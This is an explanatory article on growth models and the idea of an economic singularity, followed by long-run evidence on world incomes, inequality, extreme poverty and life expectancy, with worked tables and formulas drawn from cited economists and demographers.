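# Accelerating growth, the economic singularity, and whether progress has been exponential in human welfare

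## What do exponential progress and an economic singularity mean?

Economic growth is the increase over time in the goods and services people produce. For most of recorded history it was too slow for anyone to notice. The economist Robin Hanson's *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008) uses estimates that world output doubled about every 900 years during the farming era, and that the doubling time has fallen to about 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. Writers on technology have drawn two different claims from this change, and they often treat them as one.

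People use the phrase "exponential progress" for two claims, which obscures the fact that a person can accept either one and reject the other. The first is that technology and capitalism have made people richer, longer-lived and more equal, which anyone can check against records of incomes and deaths. The second is that a larger economy grows at a faster percentage rate, because more people and more machines come up with more ideas, so growth keeps speeding up and may reach an "economic singularity", most likely through AI.

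### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

In mathematics, exponential growth means growth at a constant percentage rate, although in everyday speech "exponential" means "very fast". Even money in a savings account at 0.1% interest grows exponentially. The three quantities in the table all start at 100 and initially grow at 2% a year. The linear quantity keeps adding 2 units a year. The exponential quantity keeps growing at 2% a year, compounded continuously. The hyperbolic quantity's growth rate rises in proportion to its size, so it grows at 2% a year at 100, 4% at 200 and 20% at 1,000.

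| Year | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 120 | 122 | 125 |
| 25 | 150 | 165 | 200 |
| 40 | 180 | 223 | 500 |
| 45 | 190 | 246 | 1,000 |
| 49 | 198 | 266 | 5,000 |
| 50 | 200 | 272 | infinite |

After ten years, the paths are so close that ordinary errors in economic data would hide the difference, but by year 49 the difference is obvious.

The doubling times explain why only the hyperbolic quantity reaches infinity in a finite time. The linear quantity takes 50 years to double, then 100 years to double again, then 200. The exponential quantity doubles about every 35 years, so by any given date it has doubled only a finite number of times. The hyperbolic quantity doubles in 25 years, then in 12.5, then in 6.25, and because each doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 50 years.

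The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, puts all three paths into one equation that economists often use:

dA/dt = k × A^r

A is the quantity, dA/dt is the amount it gains per unit of time, k is a constant, and r measures how strongly A's size feeds back into its growth. With r = 0, the gain is the same at every size, and growth is linear. With r = 1, the gain is proportional to size, and growth is exponential. Any r above 1 gives a hyperbola. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, writes r as 1 + φ and the starting value as A₀, and shows that when k = 1, A becomes infinite at time 1/(φ × A₀^φ). A larger starting value or stronger feedback brings that date closer. The table's hyperbola uses r = 2 and k = 0.0002, so with k included, it becomes infinite after 1/(0.0002 × 100) = 50 years.

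Ord shows that growth can be faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity. His test is to add up the time the quantity takes to make each small gain as it rises without limit. The quantity reaches infinity on a particular date if the total is finite, and never does otherwise. "Double exponential" growth accelerates for ever but stays finite on every date. For example, a quantity might start at 100 and grow at 2% a year, with the growth rate itself rising by 2% a year. It would reach about 560 after 50 years and about 59,500 after 100, when it would be growing at nearly 15% a year.

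Ord doubts that anyone working on such models believes the infinity will actually happen. Real processes run into limits, and what looked like an exponential or a hyperbola turns out to be the lower part of an S-shaped curve that levels off. A hyperbola is still useful because it may describe a long stretch of history better than an exponential does. If it does, growth must have stopped following the curve by the date at which the hyperbola reaches infinity.

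### What is it that grows?

The usual measure of a country's prosperity is real GDP per person. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything a country produces for final use in a year. "Real" means adjusted for inflation, and "per person" means divided by the population. Because this measure is an average, it can rise while most people's incomes stand still. Gross world product (GWP) is the equivalent of GDP for the whole world, not divided by population. It can double because people have become twice as productive or because there are twice as many of them, and for most of history population growth accounted for much of the increase.

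Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of labour and capital combined. If a bakery with the same bakers and ovens bakes 2% more bread than last year, its TFP has risen by 2%. Economists use TFP as their main measure of technological progress, though it also includes the effects of better management and anything else they have not counted as labour or capital.

None of these is a measure of how well anyone's life is going. Economists and philosophers use utility for that, a number for how good a life, or a year of life, is for the person living it. Utility can't be measured directly, and people disagree about what it should include. Most of them accept diminishing marginal utility, the rule that each extra dollar adds less to welfare the richer a person already is. An extra $1,000 a year can transform the life of a family that lives on $2,000 but might not be noticeable to a family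 that lives on $200,000.

### Where the word "singularity" comes from

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity becomes infinite, as 1/x does when x shrinks to zero. The mathematician John von Neumann seems to have been the first to apply the word to history. In 1958 his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with him about how the ever faster progress of technology seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted world population to a curve that reaches infinity on a "doomsday" date. Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* treats their work as the start of a line of research on long-run growth.

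The link to thinking machines came from the British statistician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to explain how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before 2000.

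Good argued that each machine could design a better one, but he did not establish how much better it would be or how long the design would take. Later writers have spent a great deal of effort on these questions. If every generation brings a smaller improvement than the last, the process fizzles out. In terms of the equation above, Good gave a reason for thinking that intelligence feeds back into its own growth, but he did not establish the value of r.

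Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, named the idea in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay he presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium. By "the Singularity" he meant the change that would follow the creation of minds greater than human, whether these were computers, networks that "wake up", people closely joined to machines, or humans with biologically improved brains. He wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He called it a singularity because existing models of the world would stop working there, much as novelists found that they could no longer imagine plausible futures beyond a certain point. His definition did not depend on wealth, and he thought that without superhuman minds, technical progress would bring only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

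In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) tied the Singularity to measurable trends. He argued that each stage of an evolutionary process, including technology, supplies better tools for the next, so progress speeds up. Each technology follows an S-curve and levels off, but another replaces it; he counted five successive kinds of computing hardware during the twentieth century. Kurzweil estimated that the rate of progress doubles every decade, and concluded that the twenty-first century would bring some 20,000 years' worth of progress at the rate of the year 2000. (That total comes from counting the first decade at twice the 2000 rate, the next at four times and so on. Smooth doubling gives nearer 15,000.) The figure is hard to test because progress has no standard unit, but his data on computing power per dollar are much firmer.

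Kurzweil's model of computing shows how small a change in assumptions separates very fast growth from infinite growth. Computing power rises with knowledge of how to build computers, and the work that computers do adds to that knowledge. This loop alone produces ordinary exponential growth. Kurzweil then adds spending on computers, which he assumes grows exponentially and independently of computing power, and gets double exponential growth. If he had made spending rise in proportion to computing power instead, growth would have been hyperbolic, with r = 2. Under his own assumptions, he writes that "the growth rates remain finite, albeit extraordinarily large", and that the break in history will look like a jump to infinity only from today's perspective.

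He also extended the law to the whole economy and expected its long-term growth to follow a double exponential. That claim is much bolder than the one about computers, since computing speed rose by many orders of magnitude in decades when the economy's growth rate hardly changed.

### How economists use it

Economists took up the word "singularity" to ask a narrower question. Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, noted that computing power was then doubling every two years and consumption per person every 35 years, and asked what it would take for the economy to grow as fast as computing power. He used "economic singularity" to mean very large but finite growth rates in consumption per person, far above the roughly 3% a year at which he assumed people discount the future. He thought this was possible but difficult, because a technology would have to improve nearly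 every kind of investment at once. He guessed from historical trends that this faster growth might begin in about 150 years.

Ten years later, in IEEE Spectrum, Hanson described a singularity as "an overwhelming departure from prior trends". On this account there have already been at least two, the arrival of farming and the arrival of industry. Each moved the economy from one steady exponential growth rate to another 60 to 250 times as fast. After a third jump of that size, growth would again be exponential, but world output would double every three weeks to three months instead of every 15 years. (Hanson's own figure is a week to a month.)

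William Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, describes a singularity as growth that rises ever more steeply once information technology and AI cross some boundary. In his model, the growth rate has no upper limit. To test the idea against data, he set a threshold of 20% annual growth, at which an economy doubles in just under four years. Tom Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Open Philanthropy, 2021) defines "explosive growth" as gross world product growing by more than 30% a year. By comparison, output per person in the most advanced countries has grown at about 2% a year since 1900.

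The word "singularity" therefore covers at least three different events. Aghion and colleagues separate two of them. In a "Type I" explosion, the growth rate rises without limit, but output is finite on every date. In a "Type II" explosion, output becomes infinite in finite time, which is a singularity in the strict sense. They place Kurzweil's forecast in the first group and Vinge's in the second, although Vinge's essay has no equations and his point was about minds and prediction. Nordhaus's model is Type I despite its title, because its growth rate rises exponentially but stays finite on every date. The model in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) is Type II, because data and capital accumulate, machines do more of the tasks, and output becomes infinite in finite time. Hanson's jump from one constant growth rate to a higher one is neither type. Trammell and Korinek, in *Economic Growth under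 Transformative AI*, list such a permanent rise as a separate possibility, along with the possibility that AI lowers growth.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) observes that people now use "Singularity" loosely for any rapid take-off of AI, including growth with no mathematical singularity. For most practical purposes, this looser sense of a sharp and sustained acceleration matters more than the strict one. An economy that doubled every few months would overturn people's lives whether or not its growth curve had a vertical asymptote. The strict sense matters mainly for judging arguments, because evidence that growth could jump tenfold is not evidence that it would keep rising afterward.

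### Why the two claims can come apart

Faster growth in output need not mean faster improvement in people's lives. One reason is diminishing marginal utility. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's welfare, for instance, exponential growth in income brings only linear growth in welfare. A second reason is that the gains may go mainly to owners. Hanson's essay in IEEE Spectrum includes a case where machines can do every job, output soars, and wages fall so low that most people could not live on them, while the wealth of those who own land and machine-making firms grows about as fast as the economy. He adds that a small part of this wealth would keep everyone in comfort, but it would have to be redistributed. In Nordhaus's simulation wages take off along with output, so the models disagree about whether wages would rise or fall. Output also includes things that no person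 consumes. At the extreme of Nordhaus's model, the economy consists almost entirely of information equipment producing more information equipment, all of which counts towards growth.

Lives can also improve faster than output. A vaccine that costs a few dollars may save a child's life while adding almost nothing to that year's GDP. GDP also leaves out leisure. In 1930 John Maynard Keynes predicted that rising productivity would free people from economic cares and leave them with the problem of how to fill their time "wisely and agreeably and well". Nordhaus sees no sign that people have had enough of either goods or leisure. But a country that took all its productivity gains as shorter hours would report no growth in GDP per person, though its people would be better off every year if Keynes was right about leisure.

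## How much have incomes risen, and have they become more equal?

The average person's income worldwide is now about sixteen times what it was in 1800. *Global Economic Inequality*, a chapter of the World Inequality Lab's World Inequality Report 2026, estimates that average yearly income rose from about €900 in 1800 to nearly €14,000 in 2025, both at 2025 prices. Population rose eightfold over the same period, so total output grew more than a hundredfold, or about 2.2% a year.

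Incomes first began to rise in a few countries. *Inequality Among World Citizens* (Bourguignon and Morrisson, 2002) estimates that GDP per person in 1820 was around $500 a year in China and India and about three times as much in the United Kingdom, at 1990 prices and adjusted for the cost of living. By 1910 the British figure was six times the Chinese one, and by 1950 it was ten times. From 1820 to 1950, income per person rose by slightly more than 10% in India, about 17% in China and around 400% in the European countries that industrialised first.

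Figures in *The three eras of global inequality, 1820–2020* (Milanovic, 2024) imply that average income in the United States rose from about $4,400 in 1860 to $55,300 in 2018, at 2011 prices. That is growth of 1.6% a year, or a doubling every 43 years.

### How historians estimate old incomes

Nobody measured GDP in 1800, so historians reconstruct it from surviving records of output or approximate it from what people consumed. Such estimates are still scarce after decades of work, according to *Augmenting the availability of historical GDP per capita estimates through machine learning*, which fills some of the gaps for Europe and North America.

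The main collection of historical income estimates is the Maddison Project, which continues the work of the British economist Angus Maddison. The Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *Maddison Project Database 2023* covers 169 countries up to 2022. Its estimates for 13 countries go back to centuries before the Industrial Revolution (Groningen Growth and Development Centre, *The Maddison Project*, 2024).

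To compare incomes across countries, economists adjust for purchasing power parity by converting them into international dollars, which buy the same amount everywhere. In 2018 prices in India were 29% of prices in the United States, so an Indian income converted at the market exchange rate was less than a third of its value in international dollars. The adjustment depends on surveys of prices in many countries, and no such surveys exist for 1820.

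Historians therefore start from a benchmark year with good price comparisons and work backwards using each country's growth rate. Small errors in these rates compound. Overstating a country's growth by 0.2 percentage points a year makes the estimate of its income two hundred years before the benchmark about a third too low. The choice of benchmark also matters, and Bolt and van Zanden (2025), in *Maddison‐style estimates of the evolution of the world economy*, compare the biases of using a 1990 benchmark, a 2011 benchmark, and several benchmarks at different dates.

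Even for twentieth-century Britain, the price data from 1908 to 1950 are doubtful, because two world wars brought waves of inflation and large swings in relative prices. The Maddison researchers therefore adjusted the income series for those years to fit a comparison of incomes made for 1907–09. In notes that Our World in Data (2025) reproduces, they leave it to future research to judge whether they were right.

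Bourguignon and Morrisson also estimated the uncertainty in their income estimates. They had filled gaps in the early data by assuming that a country grew at the same rate as its neighbours, so they added random errors to every figure and recalculated the results many times. For the nineteenth century they assumed errors with a standard deviation of 10%, which means that about one estimate in twenty would be wrong by more than 20%. The standard error for average world income in 1820 was only 3.5%, because errors in different countries tended to cancel out.

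But they drew each country's error independently, even though some errors affect many countries at once. When Milanovic redid their calculations with newer income estimates based on 2011 prices instead of 1990 prices, one index of global inequality for 1980 came out 11% higher.

Estimates differ even more when they define income differently. Milanovic estimates that average world income rose 7.6-fold between 1820 and 2018, about half the World Inequality Lab's figure. He starts with GDP per person but ends with the average income that households report in surveys, $7,600, which leaves out much of GDP. World GDP per person was about $15,500 in 2020. None of this casts doubt on a very large rise in incomes, but it is a good reason to distrust precise growth rates for the early nineteenth century.

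### Extreme poverty

The World Bank keeps a separate count of people in extreme poverty. In June 2025 it raised its line from $2.15 to $3.00 per person per day, after new data on prices around the world (World Bank, 2025). The line is based on the poorest countries' own poverty lines, which typically cover basic needs such as food, clothing and shelter. For a family of six, it comes to $675 a month at 2026 prices, according to World Bank economists quoted by the Ukrainian finance site Мінфін in *Світовий банк пояснив, чому рівень крайньої бідності $3 досі необхідний* (2026).

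The higher line did not mean that anyone had become poorer. The Bank revised its income estimates at the same time, partly because better surveys had found that households in many poorer countries consumed more than earlier surveys had recorded.

About 2.3 billion people lived below the $3.00 line in 1990, or 43% of the world. The World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026) puts the number in 2026 at 811 million, about one person in ten. Nearly all of the fall came before 2019, and the share of people in extreme poverty has not changed since. Between 1990 and 2019, that share shrank by about 5% of its own size each year. If that had continued, it would now be about 7%.

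One reason for the slowdown is the earlier success. The World Bank's *Poverty* attributes most of the decline since 1990 to growth in East and South Asia. The poverty rate in China, India and Indonesia is now 4% or less, so further growth there can do little to reduce the global number of poor people. Most people who are still poor live in countries that have grown slowly. Dozens of countries have poverty rates above 40%, and the Bank's economists estimate that these countries would need at least three generations to reach 3%, even if they developed as fast as the world has in the past. They are now developing much more slowly than that.

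The Bank also blames debt, the COVID-19 pandemic, armed conflict and extreme weather, all of which have hit low-income countries hardest. Over the past decade, the incomes of the poorest tenth of people grew by only 0.1% a year, compared with 2% for people in the middle of the world income distribution. The Bank expects more people to be in extreme poverty in 2030 than today unless growth picks up. It also counts 3.7 billion people living on less than $8.30 a day, and a single bad year could push many of them back into extreme poverty.

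Estimates for earlier periods use a different poverty line, so they do not form a continuous series with the Bank's. Bourguignon and Morrisson used a threshold of roughly $1 a day at 1985 prices, and found that extreme poverty fell from 84% of the world in 1820 to 24% in 1992. The number of extremely poor people rose over the same period, from about 890 million to 1.3 billion, because population grew faster than the poverty rate fell. Critics of the view that capitalism reduced poverty dispute such figures for the early nineteenth century.

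They also calculated that if every income in the world had grown at the average rate since 1820, only about 150 million people would have been in extreme poverty in 1992. Instead, the average income of the poorest fifth roughly tripled while that of the richest tenth rose almost tenfold.

### Engels' pause

Wages can stagnate for decades while output rises, even in the country where growth is fastest. In the best-known case, Britain between 1800 and 1840, GDP per worker rose by 37% and the rate of profit doubled while real wages stagnated, according to *Capital Accumulation, Technological Change, and the Distribution of Income* (Allen, 2005). Wages began to catch up only after 1840.

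The economic historian Robert Allen called this period "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, whose book on the misery of the English working class appeared in 1845, just as the pause was ending. *Engels' pause* (Allen 2009) explains it with a model of growth and saving. New technology needed machines and factories, so it raised the demand for capital, which raised profits. The owners of capital reinvested part of those profits in more machines. By mid-century there was enough capital to match the new technology, and from then on wages rose in line with productivity. Between 1840 and 1900 output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

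The economic historian Nicholas Crafts agrees that the buying power of wages grew more slowly than output per worker, but he denies that workers' share of national income fell by much. Both can be true because workers did not buy the same things they made. Suppose a weaver's wage rises by 10% while the price of cloth falls by 20% and the price of bread rises by 10%. The wage is now worth 37.5% more cloth, so the employer is handing over much more of the product for each day's work, but the wage buys no more bread than before.

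Crafts finds that wages measured in what workers produced kept pace with productivity in the medium term. He concludes that economists seeking a historical example of labour-saving technology seriously harming labour's share of income "must look elsewhere". The dispute matters a great deal for theories of how technology affects wages, though on either account weavers could buy no more bread than before.

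### Inequality between countries and within them

Economists usually measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same income and 1 when one person has all the income. It equals half the average income gap between two people chosen at random, divided by the average income. With a Gini of 0.60, the average gap between two people is 1.2 times the average income.

The Gini does not divide neatly into inequality between countries and inequality within them. For that, Milanovic uses the mean log deviation, which is the average over everyone in the world of

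ln(average income / own income)

The between-country part is what this index would be if every person received the average income of their country. The within-country part is the average of the countries' own indices, weighted by population. The two parts add up to the total. The table gives Milanovic's estimates, with both indices multiplied by 100.

| Year | Global Gini | Between countries | Within countries | Between-country share |
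|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 49 | 7 | 35 | 17% |
| 1910 | 62 | 34 | 38 | 47% |
| 1950 | 66 | 60 | 28 | 68% |
| 1980 | 67 | 67 | 27 | 71% |
| 1988 | 69 | 81 | 19 | 81% |
| 2003 | 69 | 70 | 24 | 74% |
| 2018 | 60 | 39 | 32 | 55% |

In 1820 a person's income depended mostly on their position in their own society, but by the late twentieth century it depended mostly on the country they lived in. Western Europe, North America and later Japan had industrialised, while average incomes in India and China had barely moved. Inequality within countries fell between 1910 and 1980. Bourguignon and Morrisson attribute much of the fall to redistribution in Western countries around the two world wars and to the communist revolutions.

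Since about 2000 both trends have reversed. Incomes in China, and later in India and other Asian countries, grew much faster than in the West, which sharply reduced inequality between countries. Over the same decades inequality rose within the United States, China, India, Russia and much of Europe, though not in Latin America. The fall in inequality between countries outweighed the rise within them, so inequality among the world's people fell.

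Milanovic writes that some nineteenth-century estimates of inequality within countries are "probably not better than educated guesses". His series also switches from GDP per person to household surveys between 1980 and 1988, so part of the jump between those years may come from the change of method.

Other researchers find the same sequence at different levels. The World Inequality Lab's *Global inequality from 1820 to now* (2021) estimates a global Gini of 0.60 in 1820, 0.72 in both 1910 and 2000, and 0.67 in 2020. It attributes only about 30% of global inequality in 2020 to differences between countries, compared with Milanovic's 55% for 2018. The Lab counts income before most taxes and transfers, while Milanovic uses the income after them that households report in surveys. Surveys also miss some of the income of the very rich, though Milanovic calculates that correcting for this would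 add only about 0.02 to his Gini.

The Lab is more pessimistic than Milanovic about the long run because it compares today with 1820 as well as with 1980. The poorest half of the world received 14% of all income in 1820, 6% in 1980 and 8% in 2025. The richest tenth received 50%, 52% and 53% in those years. By these estimates, the poorest half has regained only a quarter of the share it lost, but its average income is eight or nine times as high as in 1820 because total income has grown so much.

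Spending is less unequal than income. The richest tenth consumed about 40 times as much per person as the poorest half in 2000 and 18 times as much in 2025, according to Brookings' *The present and future of global inequality*. The Lab's 2025 ratio for income is 31. The rich save a larger share of their income, which probably explains some of the difference.

The fall in global inequality may be ending, because it depended heavily on China. When China was poor, its growth brought more than a billion people closer to the world average. By 2018 the average Chinese household income was about $7,000, against a world average of $7,600. Once China is well above the average, its growth will widen global inequality. Milanovic finds that differences between countries stopped narrowing after 2018, and that any further fall in inequality will depend on India and the most populous African countries.

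China's rise also makes the recent record of the world's poorest look better than it was. Between 2008 and 2018, average income in the bottom fifth of the world grew by around 7% a year. But the people in that group changed over the decade, as about 125 million rural Chinese moved out of it and people from Bangladesh, Pakistan and Nigeria, among others, took their places. Many of the newcomers fell in the ranking because their incomes grew more slowly than those of poor people in China, not because they had become poorer.

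### Why the gap in dollars kept widening

All these measures are relative, so they do not change if every income doubles, and they can fall even while the gap in dollars grows. Milanovic gives the example of two people whose incomes rise from 10 and 5 to 20 and 12. The ratio of the richer person's income to the poorer person's falls from 2 to 1.67, so relative inequality falls, but the gap between them widens from 5 to 8.

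The dollar gap between two people's incomes narrows only if the poorer person gains more dollars than the richer one, not just a higher percentage. When one income is twice the other, the lower one has to grow twice as fast to keep the gap constant. The richest tenth of the world earns 31 times as much per person as the poorest half. Since 1980, the incomes of the richest tenth have grown by 1.2% a year and those of the poorest half by 1.8%. To stop the dollar gap from widening, the incomes of the poorest half would have had to grow by about 37% a year, which no large economy has ever managed for long.

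The same arithmetic applies worldwide. Between 1988 and 2018 the global Gini fell from 69 to 60 while average income rose by 70%. The average gap between two randomly chosen people therefore grew by 47%, from about $5,600 to $8,200. In the decade after 2007, incomes grew by more than 8% a year in China, against about 2% in Germany and the United States, but the dollar gains were similar. A person in the middle of the distribution gained just over $3,000 in China, a bit under $4,000 in Germany and $2,700 in the United States.

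Milanovic thinks that absolute income gaps become uninformative over long periods, because they mostly track average income. In 1860, when 13% of Americans lived in slavery, the average gap between two Americans was about a tenth of what it is today, but few people would say the country was more equal then. Diminishing marginal utility is another reason to use relative measures. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to welfare, the difference in welfare between two people depends on the ratio of their incomes. Absolute gaps are more useful for showing who gained from growth over a decade or two, and they matter directly where people compete for the same things, such as land in a particular city.

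### Wealth

Wealth is what people own minus what they owe, and it is much more unequal than income. The richest tenth of the world's adults own three-quarters of it, the richest 1% own 37%, and the poorest half own 2%. Adults in the poorest half have about $6,500 on average, while those in the richest tenth have about $1 million.

Whether wealth has become more equal since the 1990s depends on which groups are compared. The wealth of the poorest half grew by about 3.4% a year, slightly faster than that of the richest tenth (2.9%) or the richest 1% (3.1%), so the relative gap between the poorest half and these groups narrowed. But billionaires' wealth grew by about 8% a year. Over thirty years, growth of 8% multiplies wealth tenfold, while growth of 3.4% multiplies it by 2.7. The richest 0.001%, about 56,000 adults, held almost 4% of the world's wealth in 1995 and more than 6% in 2025, three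 times as much as the poorest half of humanity, according to the World Inequality Lab's *Executive Summary* of the 2026 report.

### Which of these trends are exponential?

The growth rate of average world income has varied a lot, although income is often drawn as a smooth exponential. The table gives the rates implied by Bourguignon and Morrisson's estimates.

| Period | Growth in world income per person, a year | Doubling time at that rate |
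|---|---|---|
| 1820–1870 | 0.6% | 115 years |
| 1870–1910 | 1.2% | 56 years |
| 1910–1950 | 1.0% | 72 years |
| 1950–1970 | 2.9% | 25 years |
| 1970–1992 | 1.3% | 56 years |

Up to 1970, this series could easily be mistaken for hyperbolic growth with a pause for two world wars and a depression. After 1970, growth slowed by more than half. The World Inequality Lab, which measures income per adult, finds average growth of 1.1% a year since 1980. Growth in income per person in the United States has been much closer to exponential, at about 2% a year for more than a century. The world average has been less regular because it depends on when each large country began to industrialise.

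The extreme poverty rate can't go below zero, so it could not follow any growth curve. It fell for two centuries, fastest between 1990 and 2019, and then stopped falling. The number of people in extreme poverty rose until about 1980 and then began to fall.

Income inequality has both risen and fallen over the past two centuries. Between countries, it rose for more than 150 years and then fell by about half in three decades. Within countries, it changed little in the nineteenth century, fell for most of the twentieth and has risen since about 1980, although the World Inequality Lab finds that this rise levelled off after 2010. The richest 1% received 20% of world income in 1820, 26% in 1910, 16% in 1970 and 21% in 2020. World income per person more than doubled between 1910 and 1970, while the richest 1%'s share was falling, and kept growing after 1970, while their share was rising. The claim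 that growth makes people more equal therefore holds only for some periods and some measures.

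## How much longer do people live, and is the gain speeding up?

Since 1800, average income has risen about sixteenfold, while life expectancy has roughly doubled. *Demographic Perspectives on the Rise of Longevity* (Vaupel, Villavicencio and Bergeron-Boucher, 2020) concludes from Swedish statistics, English parish records and studies of modern hunter-gatherers that life expectancy at birth was generally below 40 before 1840. Wilmoth's *In Search of Limits* puts it at around 25 for early humans. Many poorer countries were still near 25 in 1900, when the best-off countries had reached about 50.

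The United Nations has estimates of world life expectancy going back to 1950. Statistics Times' *Demographics of World* (2026) gives the UN figure for 1950, and United Nations (2024) gives the one for 2024. Longevity Alliance's *Global life expectancy is rising once again* (2024) gives the gain since 1995 and the projection for 2054.

| Year | World life expectancy | Gain per decade since previous row |
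|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 46.4 | |
| 1995 | 64.9 | 4.1 years |
| 2024 | 73.3 | 2.9 years |
| 2054 (projected) | 77.4 | 1.4 years |

So the worldwide gain is shrinking. Hum, Verguet and colleagues (2015), in *Are Global and Regional Improvements in Life Expectancy*, found the same for 1950 to 2010, when the yearly gain fell from 5.9 months to 4.0. Average life expectancy worldwide is now higher than any country's was in 1950, when the highest was 71.6 years, according to Voronoi's *Ranked* (2026). But life expectancy in Monaco, at 86.7, is still almost 32 years higher than in Nigeria, at 55.0.

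### What a period life expectancy measures

These are all "period" life expectancies. As Our World in Data's *Life expectancy at birth* (2025) explains, statisticians take the death rates at every age in a single year and calculate how long people would live on average if they faced those rates all their lives. This figure summarises one year's deaths and does not forecast how long that year's babies will live. The world figure dropped to 70.9 during the COVID-19 pandemic, but babies born then did not lose two or three years of life, because they will not face pandemic death rates at 70.

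If death rates keep falling, babies will live longer on average than the period life expectancy at their birth. Missov and Lenart (2011), in *Linking period and cohort life-expectancy linear increases in Gompertz proportional hazards models*, consider a country where period life expectancy is 80 and rises by 2.5 years a decade. Under their assumptions, its newborns will live to about 104 on average. The average lifespan of people born in a given year is called "cohort" life expectancy, and nobody can know it for certain until nearly all of them have died.

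Both measures are averages, so an average of 40 does not mean that adults died at 40. As *The Complexity of Biological Ageing* points out, life expectancy is 40 if half of all babies die in their first year and the rest live to 80.

### Fewer deaths in childhood, then in old age

Until about 1950, life expectancy rose mainly because fewer infants, children and young adults died. In the longest-lived countries it now rises mainly because people over 65, and especially over 80, live longer. Vaupel and colleagues found that the risk of death for 85-year-old Swedes changed little before 1950. Since then, an 85-year-old Swedish woman's risk of dying within a year has fallen from about 17% to 7%. A 70-year-old Frenchwoman in 2016 had the same risk as a 59-year-old in 1966.

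Saving a child raises average lifespan far more than saving an old person. Preventing a newborn's death adds about 80 years of life, while preventing a death at 80 adds fewer than ten. Once nearly all children survive, a country cannot repeat the large gain from reducing child deaths.

### The straight line

In 1840 Swedish women had the longest life expectancy in the world, at 46 years. By 2016 Japanese women held the record, at 87. In *Broken limits to life expectancy*, Oeppen and Vaupel (2002) showed that the record had risen in a nearly straight line for 160 years, by about 2.5 years a decade. A steady gain in years means slowing growth in percentage terms, since 2.5 years is 5.4% of 46 but 2.9% of 87.

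Experts repeatedly predicted that life expectancy would stop rising. In 1928 the statistician Louis Dublin put the highest possible life expectancy below 65, a limit New Zealand had already passed. On average, countries passed such limits within five years of their publication, according to Our World in Data's *The rise of maximum life expectancy*.

Some of the data for the early part of the line are doubtful, however. Norway did not register all deaths before 1860, and New Zealand's figures left out the Maori and covered a small population of selected immigrants. Without these countries, the record looks more like a series of straight segments with different slopes.

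### Why steady progress against death adds so few years

In 1825 the British actuary Benjamin Gompertz found that an adult's risk of dying rises exponentially with age. It doubles about every eight years, according to Gavrilov and Gavrilova (2019), in *Late-life mortality is underestimated because of data errors*. As a formula:

μ(x) = α × e^(βx)

Here μ(x) is the yearly death rate at age x, α sets its overall level, and β is the rate of ageing, or how steeply the death rate rises with age. *A unifying theory of aging and mortality* estimates α = 0.000058 and β = 0.085 for American men in 2010–2019. The table uses those values, then halves the death rate at every age.

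| Age | Yearly death rate | After halving |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.95% | 0.48% |
| 68 | 1.9% | 0.94% |
| 76 | 3.7% | 1.9% |
| 84 | 7.3% | 3.7% |
| 92 | 14.4% | 7.2% |

Halving the risk of death from all causes at all ages is a huge medical achievement, but it raises life expectancy by only a tenth. After the halving, a man of 68 has the risk that a man of 60 had before, and a man of 84 has the risk that a man of 76 had. In effect every man is eight years younger, so he lives about eight years longer.

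Missov and Lenart give the exact formula for life expectancy under Gompertz's law. When α is small, it is very close to

life expectancy = (ln(β/α) − 0.577) / β

The formula gives these men a life expectancy of 79. The true figure was nearer 76, because the formula misses deaths in infancy and some in early adulthood. Successive halvings of death rates raise the formula's figure to 87, 95 and 103. Because life expectancy depends on the logarithm of α, it rises linearly when death rates fall exponentially. If death rates fall by a fraction ρ each year, life expectancy rises by ρ/β years annually. With β at 0.085, a fall of about 2.1% a year gives Oeppen and Vaupel's 2.5 years a decade. Death rates in Japan fell somewhat faster between 1960 and 2008, by an average of 2.7% a year at ages 30 to 95.

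To grow exponentially, life expectancy would have to keep doubling at regular intervals. For it to double from 79 to 158 years, death rates at every age would have to fall to about one eight-hundredth of their present level. For it to double again, they would have to fall by a further factor of nearly 700,000.

This arithmetic explains only the recent part of the line. The earlier part was driven by better survival among children, whom Gompertz's law does not describe. Vaupel and colleagues write that the causes of the straight line since 1840 are not well understood.

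### Is the line bending?

S. Jay Olshansky, a public health researcher at the University of Illinois Chicago, argued in 1990 that life expectancy was approaching a ceiling of about 85 and that the most significant gains had already happened, according to UIC Today's *Despite medical advances, life expectancy gains are slowing* (2024). In 2024 he and his colleagues examined data for 1990 to 2019 from the eight countries with the highest life expectancy. They found that gains had shrunk considerably and concluded that radical life extension is implausible this century. Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit* reports that they made one exception, for new technologies that might treat ageing itself.

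Period life expectancy can dip temporarily, so *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) instead compares people by birth year in 23 rich countries. For people born between 1900 and 1938, the highest national life expectancy rose by 0.46 years with each birth year. Had that continued, people born in 1980 would live to 100 on average. The paper uses six methods to forecast the remaining deaths of people born between 1939 and 2000. In these forecasts, the gain slows by 37% to 52%, to between 0.22 and 0.29 years per birth year, and no cohort reaches a life expectancy of 100.

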